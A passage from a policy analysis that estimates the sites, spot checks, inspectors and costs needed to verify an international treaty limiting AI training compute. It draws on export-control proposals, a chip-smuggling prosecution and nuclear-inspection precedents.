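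Even so, 25 groups of 16 H100s would cost about $12.5 million at 2025 prices, which almost any government could afford. The cap doesn't prevent cheating, but it forces a cheater to hide and coordinate more sites. It is probably more useful against companies and private groups than against a state willing to protect the operation.

The argument for such a low cap also depends on the training limit. If the treaty banned only runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, 1,600 H100-equivalents would need two years to reach the limit. At 10²⁷, the highest limit among the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, it would take 16,000. A treaty that kept the same two-year margin could raise its declaration threshold to match, and the extrapolated number of sites would fall from 54,000 to about 1,500 with the 10²⁶ limit or 250 with the 10²⁷ limit. But the treaty would then allow much larger training runs, which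 MIRI considers too dangerous.

### Fewer sites to visit, more places to search

MIRI's plan also requires states to consolidate their chips, so inspectors would not have to visit 54,000 sites indefinitely. Existing data centers with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could usually stay where they are, with added monitoring. Clusters with fewer than 1,000 would have to move into a manageable number of shared facilities. Their owners would keep ownership of the chips and use them remotely, much as cloud customers do now.

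The draft doesn't set a general rule for clusters between 1,000 and 10,000. It says that states must not keep chips in so many places that monitoring becomes infeasible, and it allows the verification body to demand further consolidation. It also suggests that inspectors should be able to get from an international airport to any cluster within 12 hours.

On the extrapolated curve, clusters of 16 to 1,000 H100-equivalents hold about 4.5 million in total, enough to fill 45 facilities of 100,000 each. Moving the chips into such facilities would cut the number of declared sites from 54,000 to about 2,200. If the chips at the roughly 1,800 sites with 1,000 to 10,000 H100-equivalents also moved, they would fill another 50 facilities, and the total would fall to about 460 sites. Consolidation could therefore reduce the number of sites to inspect by a factor of more than 100.

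Housing the chips in new facilities would cost around $50 billion, though. At the average ratio, 4.5 million H100-equivalents need about 4.3 gigawatts, more than three times the IT power of Colossus 2, and Epoch AI estimates that land, buildings and utility connections cost $12 billion per gigawatt. The low and high versions of the curve give costs of about $13 billion and $135 billion. Using spare room in existing data centers would reduce the cost, and governments and chip owners would presumably pay most of it. But $50 billion is hundreds of times what the IAEA spends on nuclear verification in a year, and the inspection work avoided might cost far less.

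A body that wants low total costs might therefore consolidate chips less and visit more data centers, or raise the threshold. But MIRI also favors consolidation because concentrated chips are easier for other states to watch and, if a government breaks the treaty, to disable.

The transition would need many more people than the years after it. Under MIRI's timetable, authorities would start monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. The smallest covered clusters would take up to two years, although the treaty text in the same draft gives states only 120 days to consolidate everything. The curve implies about 11,000 clusters between 100 and 1,000 H100-equivalents, so authorities would have to register more than 100 a day until day 100. National authorities would do most of this, but under the draft, international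 inspectors would also accompany all major transfers of chips.

Once the chips have moved, any group above the cap in an undeclared place is a violation. The verification body would then have few places to visit, but chips could be hidden in a great many others. Scher and colleagues rate satellite images as very useful for finding clusters of 10,000 or more chips and somewhat useful at 1,000, but don't list satellite images as a method for finding clusters of 100 or 16. Sixteen H100s draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as 16 American homes, too little to stand out in an office building or a factory.

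Smuggled chips make the problem worse. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought 100,000 to 1 million H100s into China. In groups of 16, these would fill 6,250 to 62,500 places, and official sales records might not lead to any of them. Mostly analysts and domestic police would have to find them, so a low cap with consolidation shifts work from routine inspectors to these groups but doesn't eliminate it.

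With a threshold of 10,000 and no consolidation, inspectors would visit about 360 sites, and analysts would mostly look for buildings that satellites can see. But a quarter of the world's computing power would be outside the system. A site just below the threshold could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 1.2 days, so this option makes little sense under MIRI's training limit. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take it more than three years.

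### Chip factories and stores

Factories would need inspection too, since a state could divert chips before they reach a data center. To track new chips as MIRI's draft requires, the verification body would have to monitor the plants that make processors and high-bandwidth memory, package and test chips, and assemble servers. Any plant the body can't monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

The number of factories is small. Baker noted in 2023 that TSMC, Samsung, Intel and the Chinese company SMIC each reported fewer than 20 modern chip plants, or fewer than 80 in total. Most of these probably don't make AI chips. Scher and colleagues write that most AI chips come from one family of TSMC processes, which only two or three plants are likely to support, and that two or three companies dominate memory production. A few dozen plants seems a reasonable allowance once packaging, testing, assembly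 and China's growing domestic industry are included.

Each chip plant matters more than a typical data center, however. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's AI chips in the third quarter of 2026, equal to 2 million H100s. If 1% of them disappeared in transit, they could form 1,250 hidden groups of 16 H100-equivalents. Baker's options for chip plants include instruments on the production machines and continuous monitoring of everything that goes through the gates. A few dozen plants with inspectors present at all hours could easily take more staff time than several hundred data centers with occasional visits.

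Chips also spend time in warehouses. Epoch AI assumes that chips go into use three months after they are sold, which suggests that about three months of global production is in storage, in transit or waiting for installation at any moment. Under the hypothetical treaty Baker describes, the most powerful chips would be allowed only at factories, data centers, declared stores and destruction sites, or briefly in transit between them.

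He also suggests requiring stores to keep chips for a minimum period. Otherwise, whenever inspectors asked to see a particular chip, the operator could claim to have just shipped it. Inspectors would also need to check that a store with thousands of chips isn't secretly running them.

There seems to be no published count of chip storage sites. Chipmakers, server companies, distributors and cloud providers may each have several, so a budget could assume 100, but that would be a guess. States could limit the number by licensing only certain warehouses, and could do the same for sites that destroy old chips.

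## How many visits and spot checks would be needed each year, and what would they cost?

Inspectors could not examine all of the world's AI chips, which probably amount to around 36 million H100-equivalents, but they could check a random sample. A serious violation takes many chips, and the sample only has to include one of them. About 8,300 spot checks a year would be enough against a violation involving 10,000 chips. Enforcing a training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, the strictest of the proposed limits, would take about 2.6 million a year.

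### The sampling formula

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) gives a formula for how many chips inspectors would have to sample to catch a prohibited training run. Baker used a simpler version to estimate what inspections would cost.

Suppose a state has declared N chips, and a violator has removed or tampered with M of them. An inspector picks one chip at random from the register and asks to see it. The chance that nothing is wrong with that chip is 1 − M/N. If the inspector makes n independent picks, the chance that all of them look fine is (1 − M/N)ⁿ. For a detection probability of p, this chance must be no higher than 1 − p. Solving for n gives the number of checks in one round of sampling, and multiplying by F, the number of rounds per year, gives Baker's formula:

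checks per year = F × log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − M/N)

If 10 of 100 chips are missing, 22 checks give a 90% chance of finding at least one missing. 22 checks are also enough if 1 million of 10 million are missing, because only the share missing matters. When the number missing (M) is a small fraction of the total (N), the result is close to F × N/M multiplied by 2.3 for a 90% chance of detection, 3.0 for 95% or 4.6 for 99%.

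Baker tested the formula on a deliberately huge stock of 2.5 billion chips. He assumed that a serious violation would take 10,000 to 100,000 chips for a year, and that inspectors sampled once a year and wanted a 90% chance of detecting it. With 10,000 chips, N/M is 250,000, and multiplying by 2.3 gives about 580,000 checks. With 100,000 chips, inspectors would need about 58,000.

For comparison, he estimated that the IAEA examines about 165,000 items a year. That includes 25,000 seals and about 140,000 items in physical inventories, assuming 250 items at each of 560 facilities. He then divided both workloads by the size of the world economy and concluded that the burden for AI would be less than ten times the IAEA's, and possibly smaller than the IAEA's.

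Twice as many chips would need twice as many checks to catch a violation of a given size. Today's stock of chips is growing much faster than the economy, so for now the number of checks would too. Baker argued that growth beyond 2.5 billion chips, about 70 times today's stock, would not increase the burden relative to the economy. That many chips would already cost about as much as all the world's research and development, so he thought the stock could double only if the economy roughly doubled too.

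### Results for today's chips

The table applies the formula to 36 million H100-equivalents, with one round of sampling per year. Every figure falls by about 40% if the true stock is 21 million and rises by about 50% if it is 55 million.

| Chips needed for a violation (H100-equivalents) | Checks for 50% detection | Checks for 90% detection | Checks for 99% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 250 | 830 | 1,700 |
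| 10,000 | 2,500 | 8,300 | 17,000 |
| 1,000 | 25,000 | 83,000 | 166,000 |
| 100 | 250,000 | 830,000 | 1.7 million |
| 16 | 1.6 million | 5.2 million | 10 million |

Raising the detection probability from 90% to 99% only doubles the work, but if the violation is ten times smaller, the work increases tenfold. The most important assumption is therefore how many chips a violator needs, which depends on what the treaty prohibits. CNAS (2024) noted that some specialized models, such as those that predict protein sequences, took only tens to hundreds of export-controlled chips to train. The bottom two rows of the table would apply to a treaty that tried to stop such models.

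The violation Baker considers, 10,000 H100s running for a year, would perform about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the speed Scher and colleagues assume. That is roughly 300 times the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in their draft treaty. A run at the limit would need only 32 H100s for a year, or 390 for 30 days.

Inspectors would need about 2.6 million checks a year for a 90% chance of detecting either version of that run. The 30-day version uses 12 times as many chips, so each sample is more likely to find it, but inspectors would have to sample 12 times as often to catch it within the month. Shavit found that stretching a run over a longer period barely helps a cheater, for the same reason. The number of checks is inversely proportional to the limit, so a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP would require about 2,600 checks a year.

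These figures apply only if a check reveals what a chip has been doing. In Shavit's proposal, each chip occasionally saves a copy of the part of the model in its memory. Inspectors later compare these copies with the developer's training records. A chip involved in a prohibited run might not have saved a copy yet, so his formula multiplies M/N by the chance that it has. If a chip saves a copy every ten days on average, that chance is 95% over 30 days. He promises detection only for runs that reach twice the limit, because copies saved before a run passes the limit don't prove a violation.

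Shavit calculated that catching a training run of about 10²⁵ FLOP within 30 days of its end would take 232,000 chip checks a year in a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. He assumed that one inspector could check at least 1,000 chips a year, which gives about 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. If they spent 42 to 54 days a year in the field, as IAEA inspectors do now, each would need to check 19 to 24 chips a day. That seems possible if the chips are in one place and the inspector only has to read a serial number, copy a log and look for damage, but it would be hard if the chips were spread over many sites.

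### How many trips would the checks take?

Inspectors checking a random sample of 8,300 chips would visit about 2,100 sites, if sites vary in size as estimated in the previous section. Around half of the checks would be at the 60 largest sites, about 70 at each. One check in eight would be at a site with fewer than 1,000 chips, but those sites would account for nearly half of the visits because inspectors would usually check just one chip at each.

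At the IAEA's average of €54,300 to €86,000 per visit, 2,100 trips would cost €114 million to €181 million a year. The actual cost should be lower, because a typical IAEA visit takes 4.7 inspector-days and looking at one chip takes less time than that. If states consolidated their chips into about 460 sites, inspectors could check the same sample in at most 460 trips, for €25 million to €40 million at the same rates.

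Inspectors could save on travel by choosing sites instead of chips and checking many chips at each one, but they would miss any violation concentrated at a site they didn't visit. Suppose there is a violation at one of the 360 sites with more than 10,000 chips. Visiting 324 different sites in a year gives a 90% chance of including that one, but an operator who has just had a visit knows there won't be another until the next year. If inspectors instead choose at random from all 360 sites every time, so that a site could have another visit the following week, they need about 830 visits for the same 90% chance.

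Once a team is on site, extra checks cost little. A small team can do 229 spot checks in a few days, which gives a 90% chance of discovering that chips are missing even if only 1% of them are.

Shavit points out that a government could make many firms each contribute a few chips to one training run, so that an audit of any single firm would probably find nothing. He proposes sampling from all the world's chips as one pool, but this requires many more checks. To catch a run the size of GPT-3, a model from 2020, inspectors would need about 24,300 checks a year for an owner with 100,000 H100s, but 2.4 million for a pool of 10 million. He therefore thinks pooling is practical only for the largest runs.

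### Earlier plans for chip registries and random checks

The most detailed cost estimates come from research on US export controls. The United States bans sales of its best AI chips to China, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, has to find out whether chips sold elsewhere end up in China. BIS does much the same job as a treaty inspector looking for missing chips, although it can also threaten to refuse future sales.

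*How to Enforce The Chip Ban* (Schneider, Fist and Heim, 2023) proposed that sellers register every controlled chip with BIS and report resales and losses. Officials would then ask the owners of randomly chosen chips to show that they still had them. The paper estimated that 5,000 inspections a year would cost less than $5 million, or under $1,000 each, and would give more than 90% confidence that nobody was smuggling enough chips for a supercomputer.

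A few months later, Grunewald and Aird (2023), in *AI chip smuggling into China*, recommended a registry that BIS could use as the basis for random inspections, or for a program in which owners mail in their chips. *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, worked out the details of such a program, using the same formula as Baker. If 10,000 of 1 million chips have been smuggled, 229 random checks give a 90% chance of finding at least one of them. Repeating this every six months would take about 460 checks a year, or roughly one for every 2,000 chips.

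CNAS estimated that each check would add $200 in shipping and staff time. The fixed costs are $9.9 million for 33 staff, $800,000 for a stock of replacement chips and $120,000 for scanners and cameras. A program of 500 checks would cost $10.9 million a year, or $21,800 per check. With 5,000 checks, the total would rise to only $11.8 million, or $2,400 per check. Under the same assumptions, sampling today's 36 million chips twice a year would take about 16,600 checks and cost around $14 million.

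Most of the difference between $14 million and the IAEA-based figures comes from having owners mail in their chips, which would be less useful under a treaty. CNAS wanted to check that chips were still outside China, and planned to give owners too little time to get one back from there. A treaty inspector needs to know whether a chip is at its declared site, and a Chinese or American operator could take one from a hidden data center in the same country and mail it in on time. The estimate also assumes that owners ship single chips, at $50 each, but a typical server holds eight, and Shavit expects owners to send whole servers to a neutral inspection site.

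Random checks also depend on a complete registry. *Why US AI Chip Export Controls Keep Failing Against Chinese Demand* (Wondrasek, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that about 660,000 H100-equivalents have reached China despite the controls. If a registry had listed all those chips under their supposed owners, about 125 random checks across the world's stock would have had a 90% chance of finding at least one missing. BIS had no such registry to sample from.

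*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) suggests that companies notify BIS when more than 100 controlled chips change owner or location abroad. Companies would have a month to do so, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs New AI Chip Notification Requirement, Whistleblower Program, Researchers Say* (2025). A smuggler could avoid triggering the requirement by moving 10,000 chips in 100 batches of 100, unless the rule treated related transfers as one.

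### An estimate of $3,000 per inspection

A more recent proposal, Grunewald's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, would have importers of AI chips hire private auditors, accredited by BIS, to carry out inspections. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), which published the proposal, estimates that about 70 inspections a month per million chips would give a 95% chance of detecting the diversion of any randomly chosen chip within six months. The inspections would cost about $2.5 million a year per million chips, or 0.005% of the chips' purchase price.

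Seventy inspections a month is 840 a year, so each one costs about $3,000. The percentage implies a price of $50,000 per chip.

An "inspection" here must mean a visit to a whole site. If auditors checked only one chip each time, 420 inspections in six months would have a 0.04% chance of including a particular chip out of a million. For a 95% chance, each visit has to account for at least 2,300 chips on average, and more if auditors return to some sites. Grunewald describes auditors who count the servers, then examine a few more closely, and who visit larger sites more often.

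His standard is also much stricter than the one in the CNAS plan. If auditors have a 95% chance of noticing that any one chip is missing, they would almost certainly notice the loss of thousands from several sites. The table compares the published estimates.

| Estimate | Chips covered | Inspections or checks per year | What they would detect | Annual cost | Cost each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schneider and colleagues | Controlled chips, millions sold each year | 5,000 | Smuggling of thousands of chips, over 90% | Under $5m | Under $1,000 |
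| CNAS, first version | 1 million | 500 | 10,000 smuggled chips within six months, 90% | $10.9m | $21,800 |
| CNAS, larger stock | 10 million | 5,000 | 10,000 smuggled chips within six months, 90% | $11.8m | $2,400 |
| Grunewald | 1 million | 840 site visits | Any one diverted chip within six months, 95% | $2.5m | $3,000 |
| Shavit | 10 million | 232,000 | A run of about 10²⁵ FLOP within 30 days, 90% | Not estimated | Not estimated |

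At Grunewald's rate, covering 36 million chips would take about 30,000 site visits a year and cost $90 million. The true number of chips would be lower, because one new chip can count as two or more H100-equivalents. Making 30,000 visits would be almost ten times as many as the IAEA makes, for about half of its verification budget. At the IAEA's average of about $59,000 per visit, 30,000 visits would cost $1.8 billion.

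Much of this twentyfold gap per visit arises because the $3,000 would probably pay for one person for a day, while the IAEA average covers several inspector-days and a share of the agency's other verification costs. An extra IAEA inspector-day costs about €4,000 ($4,300). So the IAPS figure is believable as the cost of sending one more auditor to one more data center, but too low as an international organization's average cost per visit.

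Grunewald also expects BIS to need 6 to 14 full-time staff to supervise the auditors, which would cost $1.8 million to $4.2 million a year at CNAS's figure of $300,000 per person. A treaty body would have to do this supervision itself in many countries, and also train inspectors, arrange visas and settle disputes with governments. It couldn't easily let companies choose and pay their own inspectors, because an auditor who depends on a company for business has a reason to overlook problems. BIS could penalize a dishonest auditor, but such penalties might not work if the auditor's own government was behind the violation.

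IAPS researchers disagree about whether site visits are cheap. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar 2026) calls on-site inspections effective but labor-intensive and costly, and would reserve them for high-risk exports. The disagreement is partly about who pays. A cost of 0.005% of the price of a $50,000 chip is negligible for its owner, but BIS now does only about 1,500 checks a year for all controlled goods, so even 840 visits per million AI chips would be a large increase.

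### Thousands of dummy servers

The sampling formula gives the right answer only if a check never mistakes a bad chip for a good one. A case that US prosecutors brought against three people in March 2026 shows how badly this can go wrong. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from an American manufacturer in 2024 and 2025, and that the defendants arranged for large quantities of them to go to China. The defendants are presumed innocent.

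The prosecutors allege that the defendants fooled the manufacturer's own auditors with thousands of dummy servers, non-working replicas put where the real ones should have been. Some of the dummies were allegedly used again for a Commerce Department inspection, which Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) dates to December 2025. Before the inspectors came, a surveillance camera recorded one defendant and a broker using a hair dryer to remove labels and serial number stickers, which they then attached to the dummies and their boxes.

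An inspector who counted the boxes in that warehouse would have found the right number, and might have found the right serial numbers too by comparing the stickers with a list. Checking more boxes in the same way wouldn't have helped. But if most of the servers were fake, turning on a handful chosen at random would almost certainly have revealed the fraud.

The formula can also account for inspectors who fail to recognize some of the bad chips they check. The fewer they recognize, the more checks they need, and no number is enough if the deception always works. If they recognize only one in ten, they need ten times as many checks, so a violation of 10,000 chips requires 83,000 checks instead of 8,300.

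A better check takes longer. Manufacturers often store a serial number inside the chip itself, and Shavit would have inspectors compare it with the register, then look for physical tampering. Inspectors can read the number from a running machine in a data center, but in a warehouse they would have to unpack a server, connect it to power and run a short test, so $3,000 might pay for checking only a few servers. Giving less warning would also help, because the alleged relabeling took preparation. Baker recommends that inspections often come at short notice and at random times.

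Cheaper remote methods also have weaknesses. Avellar warns that video inspections are easier to stage than physical visits, for example with AI-generated footage. Software that estimates a chip's location from signal delays might cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, according to IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, but it provides little information about chips in transit or storage.

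The export control estimates above cover only finding missing chips, so a treaty body would have to pay extra to check what the other chips were doing. Sampling also can't find chips that were never registered.

### Lost computing time

Inspections also reduce data centers' output. For comparison, Baker assumed that nuclear inspections lose the average plant two days of production a year. Nuclear energy sales make up 0.4% of the world economy, so the loss would be about 0.002% of world output.

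For AI, he assumed that examining one chip puts 100 chips out of use for a day. To have a 90% chance of catching a violation involving 10,000 chips, inspectors would need to check 0.023% of all chips each year, however many there are. Multiplying that share by 100 chips and dividing by 365 days gives a loss of 0.006% of computing time. To be cautious, he also assumed that AI chips produce all of the world's economic output. Even then, the loss would be only about three times the loss from nuclear inspections.

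The burden would be much heavier under a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, which would require 2.6 million checks a year, covering about 7% of the world's chips. If every check stopped 100 chips for a day, data centers would lose about 2% of their computing time. If it stopped only one server with eight chips, they would lose about 0.16%. Operators would therefore have good reason to insist that checks be done by reading logs, without shutting anything down.

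CNAS compared its inspection program, which would remove one chip in 2,000 each year, with ordinary hardware failures. Data centers already replace perhaps 100 chips in 2,000 each year because of failures, or 13 in the most optimistic case, so the extra work would hardly be noticeable. The figure of 100 is a rough estimate that combines Nvidia's specification for its A100 chip with failure rates from an older supercomputer. With 2.6 million checks, inspectors would examine about 144 chips in every 2,000 each year, more than the number that fail.

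### Three inspections or seven

Governments would negotiate the number of visits and may not accept the number a formula gives. The United States and the Soviet Union faced this problem when they tried to ban all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev often said that three inspections a year were enough and that any more would be spying, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, part of the official history of US foreign relations.

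A misunderstanding made matters worse. In late 1962, the American negotiator Arthur Dean had two conversations with Soviet officials without an interpreter. The officials came away believing that the United States would accept two to four inspections, but Dean insisted that he had said eight to ten.

By early 1963, the Americans were asking for seven inspections a year and the Soviets were offering three. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) argues that both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept, rather than technical calculations. An American negotiator reported at the time that the Soviet diplomat Kuznetsov also rejected any scientific basis for the number of inspections (Office of the Historian, *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*).

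Advances in detection did affect the argument, however. In March 1963, The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* described these advances and argued that the United States, by asking for only seven inspections, had tacitly admitted that it needed very few. In April, the United States and Britain offered a compromise. Papers Past's *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban* reported that the offer was believed to be 30 inspections in total, or slightly more than four a year.

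That was close to the Soviet figure, but in July Khrushchev withdrew his offer and told the American envoy he would not accept a single inspection, according to the Office of the Historian's *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16*. The two countries and Britain then banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground tests, which would have required inspections.

The dispute over four inspections doesn't fully explain why the talks failed. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and treaty language, and Khrushchev's final position suggests that he may have objected to any number of inspectors. But a quota is easy to argue about in public, and an AI treaty would probably have one. The draft by Scher and colleagues limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in any one state. Daley expects the same tension with AI as with nuclear tests, because access that reassures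 one side may also expose the other side's secrets.

A government that allows fewer visits can partly make up for it by allowing more checks during each one. At the site with 1% of its chips missing, for instance, increasing the checks from 22 to 229 raises the detection probability from about 20% to 90% without another visit. A state that worries mainly about how often foreigners enter its data centers might find this easier to accept than more visits.

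### How much certainty is enough?

None of the published estimates explains in detail why 90% or 95% is the right detection probability. In *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026), Panda and James McKeon, who both have experience with nuclear weapons policy, argue that good verification means avoiding worst-case thinking and planning. They point out that uncertainty about a rival's capabilities can itself encourage harmful behavior, and that the main obstacles to strong nuclear verification have been political. On this view, accepting a treaty with modest checks may be better than demanding near-certainty and getting no treaty.

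*If you can't trust, then verify* argues that a state needs more verification the less it trusts its adversary. It gives the example of American inspectors who spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory, X-raying every container big enough to hold a banned missile. Baker adds that weak verification gives states less reason to fear getting caught.

Which side is right depends on how the penalty for cheating compares with the gain. Suppose a state gains from cheating only if inspectors don't catch it, and faces a penalty if they do. With a 50% chance of detection, the penalty has to be at least as large as the gain to make cheating unattractive. With 90%, it only has to be one-ninth as large, and with 99%, one ninety-ninth. For an ordinary advantage, 90% or even 50% could be a strong deterrent. But if a state believes that one secret training run would give it a permanent lead over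 its rivals, no penalty may be large enough, and other states would want to stop the run rather than punish it afterward. They would then care more about finding it early than about whether the annual chance of detection is 90% or 99%.

Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons despite inspections. The inspection system of the time concentrated on declared facilities and, as Baker explains, repeatedly failed to find undeclared ones. Doubling the checks at declared sites would have done little about that. For an AI treaty, the money needed to raise the detection probability of spot checks from 90% to 99% might be better spent on looking for hidden data centers.

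Spot checks don't have to provide all the certainty on their own. If they have a 50% chance of detecting a violation each quarter, a violation that lasts all year has a 94% chance of being discovered. Four different methods with a 50% chance each would give the same result, as long as they fail independently. Baker's hypothetical system has at least five layers for detecting the use of many chips at undeclared places, including human sources and intelligence. It is hard to judge how independent these layers would be, since a government that can fake a warehouse full of servers may also be able to fake the shipping records.

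## How many inspectors would be needed without new monitoring hardware?

Spot checks can reveal missing chips, but most chips won't be missing, and a treaty would also limit how those are used. Some proposals would monitor their use with tamper-proof devices that are still in development, while others would rely on inspectors. Keeping two inspectors on duty day and night at each of 300 data centers would take a staff of about 3,150, roughly ten times as many inspectors as the IAEA has. They could confirm that no chips had left the building, but finding out what the chips were computing would take additional staff with access to the operator's software.

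### The case for people alone

*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (AI Frontiers, 2026) makes the boldest case for verification without new monitoring hardware. It proposes "whole-lab inspection," in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies, with physical access to the premises and read-only access to messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. Skeptics say the United States couldn't check on China without devices that protect trade secrets and resist tampering, which may take years to develop.

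The companies already collect much of the evidence inspectors would need. According to AI Frontiers, they log the jobs that run on their chips, and most also record employees' screens and keystrokes. Inspectors would examine the jobs using the most computing power first. They would also question staff and have AI systems search the records for possible violations. They could then enforce rules more detailed than a cap on training runs, such as limits on how long AI systems may do research without supervision.

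AI Frontiers describes a global version as "low cost" but gives no budget or number of inspectors. The cost might be low if inspectors only covered the 40 or so companies that develop the most capable models, but the proposal also calls for inspectors in data centers, and there are hundreds of large ones.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a more modest option that also relies on existing technology. Countries would declare their AI chips in a registry, and inspectors would visit to check a random sample. If an operator could move chips unnoticed between visits, inspectors would also point cameras at the chips, secure the perimeter and check everything that goes in or out.

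Scher and Thiergart estimate that chip counts could be ready in less than a year and joint checks at the entrances in less than two. MIRI's *Summary* of their work says that in-person inspections could start almost immediately, although they require physical access and therefore a more detailed agreement. That judgment is about the technology, while the number of inspectors needed depends on what they have to confirm.

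### Chips that are switched off

A shutdown is the easiest thing to verify. Inspectors could disconnect the power, seal the switches, record the meter reading and return later to check for changes. They wouldn't need to see any software. A data center with 100,000 H100-equivalents uses about 100 MW when running, so a restart would be obvious from the meter.

The seals and the meter are essential, because visits alone would almost certainly miss a violation. At the speed assumed in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, 100,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours. A meter adds up the electricity used since the last visit, so inspectors don't have to be there during the run. Quarterly visits would therefore be enough, and the earlier estimate of 270 to 340 inspectors for 300 sites would apply.

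But few chips would be off for long. Scher and Thiergart would use shutdowns only in emergencies or during a transition, because the chips may be running critical services or earning a lot of money. The draft by Scher and colleagues is also meant to preserve access to current AI applications.

### Chips that have not moved

Inspectors would compare serial numbers with the registry and carry out spot checks like those in the previous section. Between visits, cameras or people would have to watch the exits.

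The traffic at those exits would be manageable. At the failure rates CNAS assumed, a site with 100,000 chips would replace 2 to 14 of them a day. One person at the gate could check that each broken chip was on the register and record its replacement, as long as the operator sent all deliveries through one entrance.

Inspectors wouldn't need to see any software for this either. An operator could cover screens and keep inspectors out of offices, as long as it let them reach the racks.

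### Chips that are running

An inspector standing next to a chip can't tell whether it is being used to answer customers' questions or to train a banned model, because the same chip can do both. This is the main weakness of relying on inspectors, and getting around it requires either access to code or restrictions on how the chips are connected.

One way to verify a treaty without new monitoring hardware is for operators to log every job and for inspectors to verify enough entries to show that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a violation. Scher and Thiergart suggest rerunning some of the declared jobs in a data center that both sides trust.

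A lower training limit requires more precise accounting. Under a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, the smallest prohibited run would use 0.03% of the annual capacity of a site with 100,000 H100s, so inspectors would have to account for nearly every hour of every chip. Under a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, it would use 32%, so a much rougher log would be enough.

Inspectors could also measure the chips' power use while reading the code for an approved job, then check later that the pattern hadn't changed. Scher and Thiergart warn that power readings are easy to fake without this temporary access to code. For example, a state could make training look like ordinary use by running it 20% more slowly, a slowdown it could easily accept.

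AI Frontiers is more optimistic, comparing hiding a training run from inspectors inside a company to taking off from an airport without the air traffic controller noticing. Hiding a run may be that hard if employees are free to talk and the logs are genuine. But a government directing the violation could coach employees and prepare fake logs, so inspectors would need their own measurements to check both.

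The number of reviewers depends on how many jobs companies run, rather than on how many buildings they have. Suppose, using invented figures, that 40 companies each start 2,000 jobs a day, and that reviewers spend two hours on each of 5% of those jobs. That is 1,400 hours a week per company. If a reviewer has 32 working hours a week after leave and training, each company needs 44 reviewers, or about 1,750 in total. At the lower end of frontier engineers' pay, they would cost close to $1 billion a year.

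If AI tools cut the average review to 15 minutes, about 220 people would be enough. AI Frontiers suggests that inspectors could use either the company's own AI agents or trusted outside systems. A government that suspected the company of cheating would presumably insist on outside systems.

Restricting the connections between chips would avoid most of the code review. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of chips (128, for example) with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Such a group can still exchange text with users, but it can't efficiently share a large training run with other groups. Inspectors would check cables and network equipment, and cameras would show whether anyone had changed them. However, the connections might be too slow for permitted uses such as generating video.

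This method wouldn't work under the strictest training limit, because a group of 128 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 91 days with no outside connection. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take the same group 25 years. Technicians who inspect cables could therefore replace many software reviewers under a treaty with a higher limit, but not under Scher and colleagues' draft unless the groups were much smaller.

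### How many people does a permanent presence take?

Visits every few months leave long gaps, and Scher and colleagues want inspectors at declared sites continuously, at least at first. The number of inspectors needed for this depends on the number of posts, which are positions staffed around the clock.

A week has 168 hours. With a 40-hour working week, filling one post takes 168 ÷ 40 = 4.2 people. If leave and training take up a fifth of their time, each person is available for 32 hours a week, and the post needs 168 ÷ 32 = 5.25 people. Two posts at each of 300 sites therefore need:

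300 sites × 2 posts × 5.25 people = 3,150 inspectors

Longer shifts would barely reduce the number of inspectors needed. Inspectors who worked 12 hours a day for three weeks and then had three weeks off would average 42 hours a week, so staffing one post around the clock would still take four people, not counting cover for leave and training.

With two posts, one inspector could watch the gate while the other walked around the building. Many sites would need more posts. A campus with eight buildings, like OpenAI's in Abilene, would need ten posts if it had one inspector per building and two at the gates, and filling them would take about 53 people. Cameras could replace most of the people inside, but then the body would not be relying on inspectors alone.

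At the IAEA's full cost of $184,000 per staff member, 3,150 inspectors would cost about $580 million a year, around three times the IAEA's regular budget for nuclear verification. That doesn't include the many other staff who support inspectors, or the software reviewers.

### Thirty Americans beside a missile factory

The best precedent for stationing inspectors permanently is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union banned a class of missiles. Each side could keep up to 30 inspectors at one of the other's factories, 24 hours a day, for up to 13 years. The Americans went to Votkinsk, a city near the Ural Mountains, and the Soviets went to Magna, Utah.

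The inspectors at Votkinsk had a narrow task. According to the history *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, they patrolled the perimeter and checked what came out of the gates but could not enter the plant. The plant still made a permitted missile, the SS-25, that closely resembled the banned SS-20. One difference was the length of the second stage, which was 3.07 meters in the SS-25 and 2.87 meters in the SS-20. The inspectors measured railcars leaving the plant and could look inside a missile's canister eight times a year.

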